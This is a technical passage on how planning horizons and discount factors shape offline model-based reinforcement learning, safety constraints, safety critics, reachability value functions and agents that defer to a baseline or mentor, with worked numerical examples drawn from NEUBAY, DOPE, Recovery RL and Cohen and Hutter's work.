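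With K = 10 and M = 1,000, the agent makes eleven choices (steps 0 to 10). Always choosing the greedy action earns 11 and then loses 1,000, totaling −989. Always choosing the patient action earns 0. An agent that counts rewards only up to step 10 compares 11 with 0 and chooses the greedy action. Raising M to a million would not change this choice, because the loss has no weight in the agent's objective.

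Nidadala and Guthi include K-step targets among the methods at risk and cite the work of Park and colleagues. But the example does not affect every kind of horizon reduction:

| What the agent shortens | Score for always choosing greedily | Score for always being patient | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective, after step 10 | 11 | 0 | Greedy |
| Value targets or rollouts, with a correct value estimate after 10 steps | −989 | 0 | Patient |
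| Only the sum of uncertainties | −989, minus any penalty for the first 10 steps | 0 | Patient |
| Nothing, but γ = 0.9 | −307 | 0 | Patient |

With a 10-step target, the agent adds ten rewards of 1 to the value of the state it has reached. If the flag is set, that state is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999, so the total is still −989. This calculation works only if the state includes the flag and some records run to the end of an episode. An agent that cuts only the sum of uncertainties also avoids the greedy action, but it leaves no margin for uncertainty about the size of the loss.

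A low γ can produce the same mistake, as the earlier example of a delayed loss showed, but only when M is small enough. At γ = 0.5 the greedy rewards are worth 2.0, which outweighs a loss of 1,000 (0.5 after discounting) but not one of 10,000 (4.9). Discounting shrinks a late loss by a fixed factor, so a large enough loss still outweighs the greedy rewards.

The other two tasks remove necessary information from the data. In one, the training segments begin after the decisive action. In the other, two branches look the same to the agent until a point that no segment reaches. The failures come from cropping the records and hiding part of the state, so more data of the same kind would not help. Nidadala and Guthi go too far in stating their result for any learner restricted to segments of a fixed length. Ordinary one-step learning trains on single transitions, and it solves the greedy task because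 the state carries the flag from one segment to the next.

Their practical warning still holds for planners that look K steps ahead without estimating the value of what comes after, and for models trained to maximise the reward within a window. These methods are safe if the shortened return ranks policies in the same order as the full return. Good benchmark scores cannot show that the rankings will match on a new task, where a large loss may come later than any loss in the benchmark.

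### Why short rollouts overestimate value

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* presents an agent, NEUBAY, that puts more steps between one value estimate and the next, as Park and colleagues' method does. The two papers seem to contradict each other because NEUBAY needs simulated runs of hundreds of steps. Park and colleagues take the steps from the records, which contain no model errors but follow the old policy, while NEUBAY takes them from a learned model, which can follow the new policy but may be wrong.

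NEUBAY maximises the average return over many plausible models without penalising disagreement among them. The paper illustrates the reason with a choice between two slot-machine arms over 100 pulls. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always pulls that arm. A NEUBAY agent remembers earlier pulls in the episode, so it can try the unknown arm and switch back. If the unknown arm almost never pays, the agent loses about 5 payouts over ten trial pulls. If it almost always pays, the agent gains nearly 50 more over the whole episode. The example favours the NEUBAY agent because no single pull does lasting harm.

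Earlier model-based offline agents commonly combined a penalty like MOPO's with rollouts of 1 to 5 steps. Short rollouts limit model errors, which grow as each predicted state becomes the input for the next. But every rollout ends in a value estimate, often for a state that appears only at the ends of rollouts. The agent uses this estimate in its targets and never corrects it. The policy is also trained to choose actions with high estimates, so the estimates at these end states tend to be too high.

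That final estimate has a weight of γᴷ. At γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 50 adds 48 to the target after 5 steps, 26 after 64 steps and 4 after 256. The error can also compound, because the same network estimates the values of the end states. If each estimate adds a new bias b to the discounted bias from the end of its own rollout, the total is again b/(1−γᴷ), which is 20b for K = 5, 2.1b for K = 64 and 1.1b for K = 256. A penalty can limit this growth, but without one a short rollout leaves nearly all of it.

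The paper proves a bound with the same structure, a discounted sum of update errors plus γᴷ times the error at the end. But the bound measures errors against the policy's value in the learned model, so it leaves out the model's own errors. It therefore doesn't show that long rollouts are good, although it does explain why short ones are bad.

### Letting the model's uncertainty decide

NEUBAY has no fixed K. It trains 100 models and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of their average predictions. The method then has four steps:

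1. Calculate this uncertainty for every recorded state and action, and set the threshold at a chosen quantile, ζ.
2. Pick a random point in the records and one of the 100 models, and keep that model for the whole rollout.
3. Simulate until the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the episode reaches its time limit or the task itself ends.
4. Unless the task itself has ended, add the discounted value estimate for the last state.

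At ζ = 0.9, a tenth of the recorded steps have uncertainty above the threshold. If simulated steps crossed it equally often and independently, rollouts would last about 10 steps, compared with about 100 at ζ = 0.99 and 1,000 at ζ = 0.999. NEUBAY uses ζ = 1, which sets the threshold at the highest uncertainty of any recorded step, so a single unusual step can determine it.

In 21 of 23 tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000. Earlier methods that stopped rollouts based on uncertainty also had a fixed limit, such as 5, 10 or 16 steps, because they were designed to keep rollouts short.

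Rollouts of this length need a stable model. NEUBAY normalises the features inside each network. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so the total distance grows at most linearly with the number of steps. In a test on HalfCheetah, predictions without this normalisation diverged after about 10 steps. With normalisation, the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and accumulated prediction error was 0.80. The threshold therefore stops many inaccurate rollouts but lets some through.

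Using the same model for a whole rollout preserves errors that all its steps share. In the machine example from the beginning, the breakdown rate is either 5 or 15 per cent and γ = 0.9. Averaging over rollouts that each use one rate gives the correct average value of 5.58. Earlier methods picked a model again at every step. Doing the same with the breakdown rate is equivalent to using a constant rate of 10 per cent, which gives 5.26.

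### Scores, and where the conservative methods win

NEUBAY's average scores are close to those of the best conservative methods on one benchmark and well below them on the others. For the robot hand and the mazes, the table compares it only with the best competing model-based method.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running and hopping | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running and hopping | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
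| D4RL robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| D4RL antmaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

It had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant. On one Walker2d dataset it scored 106.4 against a previous best of 95.5, but its standard deviation across six seeds was 23. The researchers also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. The competing methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but this tuning isn't possible when an agent has to learn entirely offline.

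The type of data explains much of the pattern. On low-quality data, such as records of random behaviour, NEUBAY was among the best methods in 5 of 11 tasks. It was among the best in 5 of 7 tasks with moderately good and varied data, but in only 3 of 15 where the data came from a fairly good policy that behaved much the same way each time. On one Hopper dataset of that kind, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score to 105.8.

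It did worst in the mazes. The paper gives several reasons, including narrow data, hard-to-model contacts between the robot and its surroundings, and rewards that come only at the goal. The pessimistic agent of Ghasemipour and colleagues, which has no model of the environment, averaged about 84 on six mazes of the same kind.

The researchers changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. The averages in the last two columns are higher than in the previous table because they exclude tasks on which NEUBAY scores zero.

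| Version | D4RL running and hopping | NeoRL | Robot hand | Antmaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY (ζ = 1, no penalty) | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| ζ = 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| ζ = 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| ζ = 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Penalty of 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| Penalty of 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
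| 5 models instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

Stopping early does by far the most damage outside the mazes. At ζ = 0.9, scores were close to zero on 16 datasets, and the value estimates were far above what the policies earned. This fits the explanation that values are overestimated at the ends of rollouts. The stopping point mattered much less in the mazes, so something else must limit the agent there.

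A penalty weight of 1 subtracts one unit of reward from a step with the average uncertainty of the recorded data. At γ = 0.99, a long plan of such steps would lose 100 units in total, compared with 4 units at a weight of 0.04. The smaller penalty left scores on the D4RL running tasks almost unchanged. But the versions with a penalty kept the settings that suited NEUBAY without one, so their results probably understate what a carefully tuned penalty could do. Scores on three datasets improved a great deal with a penalty, each at a different weight.

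Memory was meant to let NEUBAY's agent adapt during an episode when its model was wrong, which was the original argument for dropping the penalty. Without memory, the agent lost only 4 points on the D4RL running tasks and gained 2 on NeoRL. Its performance on those tasks seems to depend more on long rollouts than on this adaptation.

### Where the pessimism goes

Whether a stopping rule is pessimistic depends on the value the agent assigns to the point where it stops. Suppose a rollout earns 1 per step and crosses the uncertainty threshold after 30 steps, in a state with an estimated value of 80. At γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards add up to 26. NEUBAY adds the discounted value of the final state, 0.74 × 80, for a total of 85. If the agent counts nothing after the stop, the total stays at 26. MOReL ends the rollout in a permanent state with a large penalty, and if that state is worth −100,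 the total is −48. The rollout stops at the same step in all three cases, but only MOReL's penalty trains the policy to avoid stopping there.

MOReL therefore moves the pessimism into its stopping rule. NEUBAY removes it from the rule and relies on the value estimate at the edge of the data, where such estimates are least reliable. Long rollouts give that estimate less weight, but they don't make it more accurate. If the model becomes uncertain after five steps, the estimate still has 95 per cent of its weight, and nothing discourages the policy from entering the uncertain region. This may be partly why NEUBAY does poorly on narrow data, where a new policy soon goes outside what the data covers.

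Some caution remains in other parts of the method. The best share of real data in training was often much higher than the 5 per cent that conservative methods commonly use, and the paper describes a large share as a softened form of regularisation. Very low learning rates for the memory network also slow the growth of overestimates. The paper's definition of "explicit conservatism" excludes general online-learning remedies for overestimation. The paper also recommends lowering γ when estimates rise too far. For a 64-step rollout, lowering it from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the weight of the final estimate from 0.53 to 0.04, but it also has the effects on distant rewards described earlier.

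The threshold also applies to each step separately, so a rollout can pass through 500 steps that each fall just below it, however much uncertainty they add up to. For the machine with 1,000 observations, "running" is the best-recorded state, so the rule would be unlikely to stop the rollout, although the long-run value has a standard deviation of 7.9. Infoprop, a method for online agents, partly addresses this problem by also stopping when the uncertainty accumulated along a rollout becomes too large.

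Long rollouts and an uncertainty penalty can work together. ADM-v2 simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and subtracts an uncertainty penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports that ADM-v2's longest rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong and could do harm when it was weak. The same paper suggests putting uncertainty penalties back into NEUBAY for safety-critical uses.

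## Safety constraints and deferring to a fallback

An agent with a fallback, such as a baseline policy or a mentor, needs a rule for when to defer to it. A long horizon can make uncertainty so large that the agent always defers, while a short one can leave out harm that comes late.

### How much data it takes to stop deferring

Let acting earn 0.1 per step more than the fallback, with rewards of at most 1. Over the effective horizon, the advantage adds up to 0.1H. If β = 1 and √U is Hᵃ/√n after n observations, the agent acts once 0.1H exceeds Hᵃ/√n, which means

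n > 100 × H²ᵃ⁻²

Under a simpler rule, the agent asks for help whenever √U exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, the agent acts on its own only once n is above H²ᵃ. The table gives the number of observations each rule requires.

| √U | Compare with fallback, H = 10 | Compare with fallback, H = 100 | Fixed threshold, H = 10 | Fixed threshold, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √H/√n | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
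| H/√n | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| H^1.5/√n | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| H²/√n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

The rules agree at H = 10 because the advantage equals 1 there. At H = 100, the fixed threshold requires 100 times as much data in every row, so the agent asks more often even in the first row, where a longer horizon should make it ask less often.

A fixed threshold can also trigger a request for advice that would not change the decision. In the earlier example, where the owner is offered 4 for the machine, √U is 1.32. With a threshold of 1, the owner asks for advice even though keeping the machine is right at either breakdown rate.

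Dividing √U by H and using a threshold of 0.1 gives the same numbers as the comparison with the fallback, but it can miss a single large loss. In the earlier gate example, an error 30 steps ahead with a standard deviation of 10 adds 0.4 to √U at γ = 0.9, 7.4 at 0.99 and 9.7 at 0.999. The last two exceed the fixed threshold of 1. Dividing by H reduces the three values to 0.04, 0.07 and 0.01, all below 0.1, so the agent never asks.

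All of these numbers depend on data continuing to come in while the agent defers. If the fallback is to stop, the agent learns nothing more and may never act again. An offline agent has the same problem. Deferring to a baseline policy or a mentor does provide data, but only about the actions that the policy or mentor takes.

### Learning from a safe baseline

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, and Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, study agents that learn while they act and must stay within a safety limit throughout. An episode lasts K steps without discounting, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost of every policy the agent uses must stay below the limit. The agent starts with a baseline policy and knows that its cost is below the limit. Before each episode,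 it goes through four operations:

1. Estimate the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from the records.
2. Raise each estimated cost by a margin for lack of data, which gives a pessimistic cost.
3. Use the baseline policy if there is too little data to find any policy that passes the limit on pessimistic cost.
4. Otherwise, choose among the policies that pass, using reward estimates that include a bonus for unfamiliar actions.

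In both algorithms, as in pessimistic value iteration, the margin is about K/√N for a state and action with N records, and the margins add up to about K²/√N over an episode. This total must fall below the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit, which takes about K⁴/gap² episodes. The bounds proved in both papers include this K⁴ factor. Bura and colleagues' bound also has factors for the number of actions and for S², where S is the number of states, while Liu and colleagues' bound has S³.

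If the gap stays the same, doubling the length of an episode multiplies the bound on baseline episodes by 16. If the designer sets the limit per step, the gap doubles too, and the bound of Bura and colleagues rises only fourfold. These growth rates match the last row of the table above, where a fixed threshold requires H⁴ observations and a comparison that scales with the horizon requires H².

At first, even the baseline fails the test. In OptPess-LP, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues, the agent is given the baseline's true cost but still computes a pessimistic estimate of it from its own records. It keeps using the baseline until that estimate falls below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit, which is 3 if the true cost is 1 and the limit is 5.

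Those numbers match one of the test tasks in "DOPE". A wireless station sends video to a device and may use its fast service at most five times on average in a ten-step episode. The state is the number of packets in the device's buffer, from 0 to 20. For 99 per cent confidence over 100 million planned episodes, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give margins that add up to about 12,500/√N, where N is the number of records the agent has of each state-action pair that the baseline uses. The total falls below 2 when N reaches about 39 million.

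In experiments by Bura and colleagues, OptPess-LP stayed with the baseline for long stretches and performed very badly. Their algorithm, DOPE, began to improve much sooner. Neither broke the limit, but an algorithm without pessimistic costs broke it repeatedly. Bura and colleagues attribute the earlier improvement to DOPE's extra optimism, since it plans with the most favourable transition probabilities the data allow. But DOPE also has narrower margins, which depend on the estimated variance of each transition. If every action has three equally likely next states, about 300,000 records per pair are enough for the baseline to pass. The narrower margins could therefore explain much of the improvement.

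The experiments do not test the effect of the horizon, because episodes in the three tasks last only 6, 7 and 10 steps. At 100 steps, the bound on the number of baseline episodes would be 10,000 times as large as at 10 steps if the gap stayed the same, and 100 times as large if the gap grew in proportion to episode length.

Once the baseline passes, the agent can move away from it gradually. If the baseline's pessimistic cost is 3, a new policy's is 43 and the limit is 5, the agent can follow the new policy in 5 per cent of episodes and the baseline in the rest, because 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 43 = 5. Liu and colleagues use such mixtures in their proof. The limit applies only to expected cost, so this guarantee is too weak for harm that must never happen even once. In the episodes that use the new policy, the cost could reach 10, twice the limit, while the average over all episodes stayed below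 1.5.

Liu and colleagues also cover the case where a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know one. Their second algorithm tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks as data accumulate. The total violation stays below a constant however many episodes the agent runs, but with a fixed gap this constant grows as K⁵. Without a fallback, a longer horizon therefore increases the possible violation during learning instead of lengthening the wait.

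### Safety critics with their own discount factor

Robots that learn from camera images can't count visits to each state. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, instead train a network called a safety critic to estimate the discounted risk of breaking a safety constraint:

risk now = chance of a violation now + chance of none × γᵣ × expected risk at the next step

Here γᵣ is a discount factor for risk alone. One policy pursues the task, using an ordinary γ. If the critic estimates that the risk of an action this policy proposes is above a limit, a second policy takes over and tries to reduce it. An episode ends after a violation, so at γᵣ = 1 the equation gives the probability that a violation ever happens. When γᵣ is below 1, it gives the probability that a violation happens before a random ending, which occurs with probability 1−γᵣ after each step.

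If the hazard, the chance of a violation at each step, is 0.001, the risk is 0.001/(1 − 0.999γᵣ). The table shows the results for a limit of 0.1.

| γᵣ | Risk at a hazard of 0.001 | Highest hazard the limit allows | Chance of a violation in 1,000 steps at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.11% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.011% | 11% |

The limit blocks a hazard of 0.001 per step only at γᵣ = 0.999. Whether the limit should block it depends on how long the robot will run. Over ten steps, the chance of a violation is 1 per cent, so the critic with the longest horizon would stop a fairly safe robot. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is 63 per cent, but the other two critics would let the robot continue.

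With a longer horizon, an agent also needs more evidence to show that it meets the constraint. To be 95 per cent confident that the hazard is below the highest allowed level, it needs about 270 steps in a row without a violation at γᵣ = 0.9, 2,700 at 0.99 and 27,000 at 0.999. Recovery RL uses the higher of two critics' estimates instead of requiring this evidence, so it makes a much weaker allowance for lack of data.

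With a short horizon, the critic's risk estimate can rise too late to avoid a delayed harm. A violation certain to happen in t steps has a risk of γᵣᵗ, which exceeds 0.1 only within the last 21 steps at γᵣ = 0.9, compared with 229 at 0.99 and 2,301 at 0.999. At γᵣ = 0.9, the recovery policy would therefore take over too late to turn back in a 30-step one-way passage like the one described earlier.

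Thananjeyan and colleagues observed the opposite problem in their navigation tasks. Raising γᵣ gave the critic more information about later violations, but when it was too high, the estimated risk spread over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. For example, suppose every step carries a 0.001 chance of a violation, and one action adds an immediate 20 per cent chance. At γᵣ = 0.9, the risk is 0.21 for that action and 0.01 for the others. At γᵣ = 0.999, the risks are 0.60 and 0.50, so both exceed a limit of 0.1, and a modest error in the network could reverse their order.

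Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method on six simulated tasks, and three times on a surgical robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γᵣ and the limit for Recovery RL first and then gave the same values to the competing methods, which may have favoured their own. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that such a warning could be used to call a human supervisor instead, which would help only if the warning came early enough.

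A designer who raises γᵣ can also raise the limit, so that the allowed hazard stays the same. For a hazard of 0.11 per cent per step:

| γᵣ | Limit | Furthest certain violation it blocks | Largest one-off risk it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 42 steps ahead | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 229 steps ahead | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.53 | about 640 steps ahead | 53% |

The longest horizon now gives the earliest warning without blocking ordinary behaviour, but the high limit allows an action with an even chance of immediate disaster if the rest of the plan is safe. No single pair of γᵣ and limit handles both cases, but two critics could if one had a short horizon and a low limit and the other had a long horizon and a high limit.

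### Discounting the worst moment

Some safety methods look for the worst moment on a path instead of adding up risk. Let ℓ be a number that is negative in a safe state and positive in a violation, so that −1 means one metre clear of an obstacle. Without discounting, the value of a state is the highest ℓ that the agent will ever reach from there:

V(now) = max{ℓ(now), V(next)}

This equation is hard to learn from. For a robot that stands still forever at ℓ = −1, it becomes V = max{−1, V}, which any number from −1 upwards satisfies. If the learner starts with a wrong estimate of +5, updating never corrects it, and the robot stays in its fallback although it is perfectly safe. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that the undiscounted update is not a contraction, meaning that it doesn't reliably shrink errors. Fisac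 and colleagues therefore added a discount factor in 2019. *λ-Reachability* (2026) states their equation as

V(now) = (1−γ) × ℓ(now) + γ × max{ℓ(now), V(next)}

The estimate starts at +5, and each update now moves it towards −1. It falls below zero, and so counts as safe, after 179 updates at γ = 0.99 and 1,791 at γ = 0.999. At both settings, the value for the robot that stands still converges to exactly −1. A longer horizon slows learning here but doesn't make a safe state look dangerous, whereas in Recovery RL a small hazard adds up to a large risk over a long horizon.

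A short horizon can still hide delayed harm. If a car stays at ℓ = −1 for t steps and then crashes with ℓ = +1, the equation gives V = 2γᵗ − 1 at the start. V is positive only if the crash is at most 6 steps away at γ = 0.9, 68 at 0.99 or 692 at 0.999. For a crash 50 steps away, V is 0.21 at γ = 0.99, which marks the starting state as unsafe. At γ = 0.9 it is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a car that never crashes.

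*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a discounted operator of this kind and notes that the equation approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1. However, an agent trained at a fixed γ can still misplace the boundary between safe and unsafe states. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) makes the related objection that some discounted versions obtained a contraction by changing what the value means. It proposes a different update meant to preserve the boundary, and reports close agreement with exact numerical solutions.

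Like the cost limits of a constrained Markov decision process, these equations include no margin for the agent's lack of data.

### Asking a mentor

All of these rules need a cost signal or some other definition of what counts as unsafe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent for cases where nobody can write that definition down. The agent has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. It keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. At every step, it does the following:

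1. Take the most probable models until together they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95 per cent.
2. Find the policy with the highest value in the worst of these models. That worst-case value is the pessimistic value.
3. Draw one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and compute the value of the mentor's policy in that world.
4. Ask the mentor to choose the action if this value exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise follow the pessimistic policy.

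The discount factor affects how often the agent asks because it sets the scale of the values. Cohen and Hutter multiply each discounted sum by 1−γ, which is the same as dividing it by H, so every value lies between 0 and 1. An advantage of 0.1 per step therefore counts as 0.1 at any horizon. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, as in one of their examples, the agent asks with a probability of 5 per cent. A one-off gain of 1 counts as 0.1 at H = 10 but 0.001 at H = 1,000, so the agent asks about it much less often at the longer horizon.

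Consider again the machine with a breakdown rate of 5 or 15 per cent. The mentor runs the machine just as the agent would, and the agent has drawn the lower rate. Ignoring a technical condition of the theory that real rewards stay above zero, the agent asks with these probabilities:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown is final | 13% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Repair chance of 10% per step | 11% | 13% | 13% |

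If the machine can't be repaired, a longer horizon H makes the agent less likely to ask. The machine will break down early in the horizon at either breakdown rate, so the difference in value between the two rates is small compared with H, even though it rises from 2.6 to 13 in undiscounted units of reward. If the machine can be repaired, the breakdown rate affects earnings over the whole horizon, and lengthening the horizon hardly changes the probability of asking.

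Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero over time, and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's. They assume that the true world and the true mentor are among the agent's models. The result does not establish how long this takes, or even that the total number of questions is finite. For example, 1/t and 1/√t both tend to zero, but an agent that asked with probability 1/t at step t would ask about 14 times in the first million steps, while one that asked with probability 1/√t would ask about 2,000 times.

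The proof suggests how the horizon matters. It assumes that the mentor keeps beating the agent by some fixed margin, then shows that the agent's predictions under the mentor's policy become accurate over longer and longer stretches. The mentor's advantage would then have to lie further and further in the future, until discounting made it smaller than the margin. For a margin of 0.07, the stretches must reach 34 steps at γ = 0.9, 349 at 0.99 and 3,505 at 0.999. If the agent asked the mentor with a probability of 5 per cent at each step, the chance of 34 mentor-led steps in a row would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. A real agent might learn from much shorter stretches, but the proof does not guarantee this.

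Cohen and Hutter would prefer finite bounds but note that bounds on regret are impossible in fully general environments, because these can contain traps an agent cannot escape. They cite a bound that Kosoy proved in 2019 for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of possible models. A designer who wants to know how long an agent will keep asking its mentor for help therefore has to assume more about the world than Cohen and Hutter do.

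Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the agent can consider a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Until the event happens, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If the agent's chosen share of belief is high enough, this model stays among those it considers. An action that would cause the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

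The probability that the agent ever causes the event on its own is at most

(1 − share of belief covered)/(c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the probability of the "pays nothing" model relative to it. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the agent must cover 99.999 per cent of its belief to keep this probability at 1 per cent. Such an agent also takes seriously many models in which harmless novelties end in disaster, so it may depend on the mentor for a very long time.

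The discount factor does not appear in this bound, but it affects how close the agent gets to a disaster before stopping. If the disaster is 50 steps away, predicting it lowers the value of a steady reward by only 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.9, compared with 61 per cent at γ = 0.99. The agent with γ = 0.9 may therefore enter a one-way corridor and ask for help only at the far end, where every action leads to the disaster. The theorem still holds because the mentor takes the final step into the disaster.

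The theorem also applies to entering the corridor, provided the agent's models can represent that event. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would then refuse or ask at the entrance, whatever its γ. But recognising a corridor that ends in disaster is usually more complicated than recognising the disaster itself. If the agent gives more complicated models lower initial probabilities, c is smaller for the entrance, and the agent must cover an even larger share of its belief to get the same protection.
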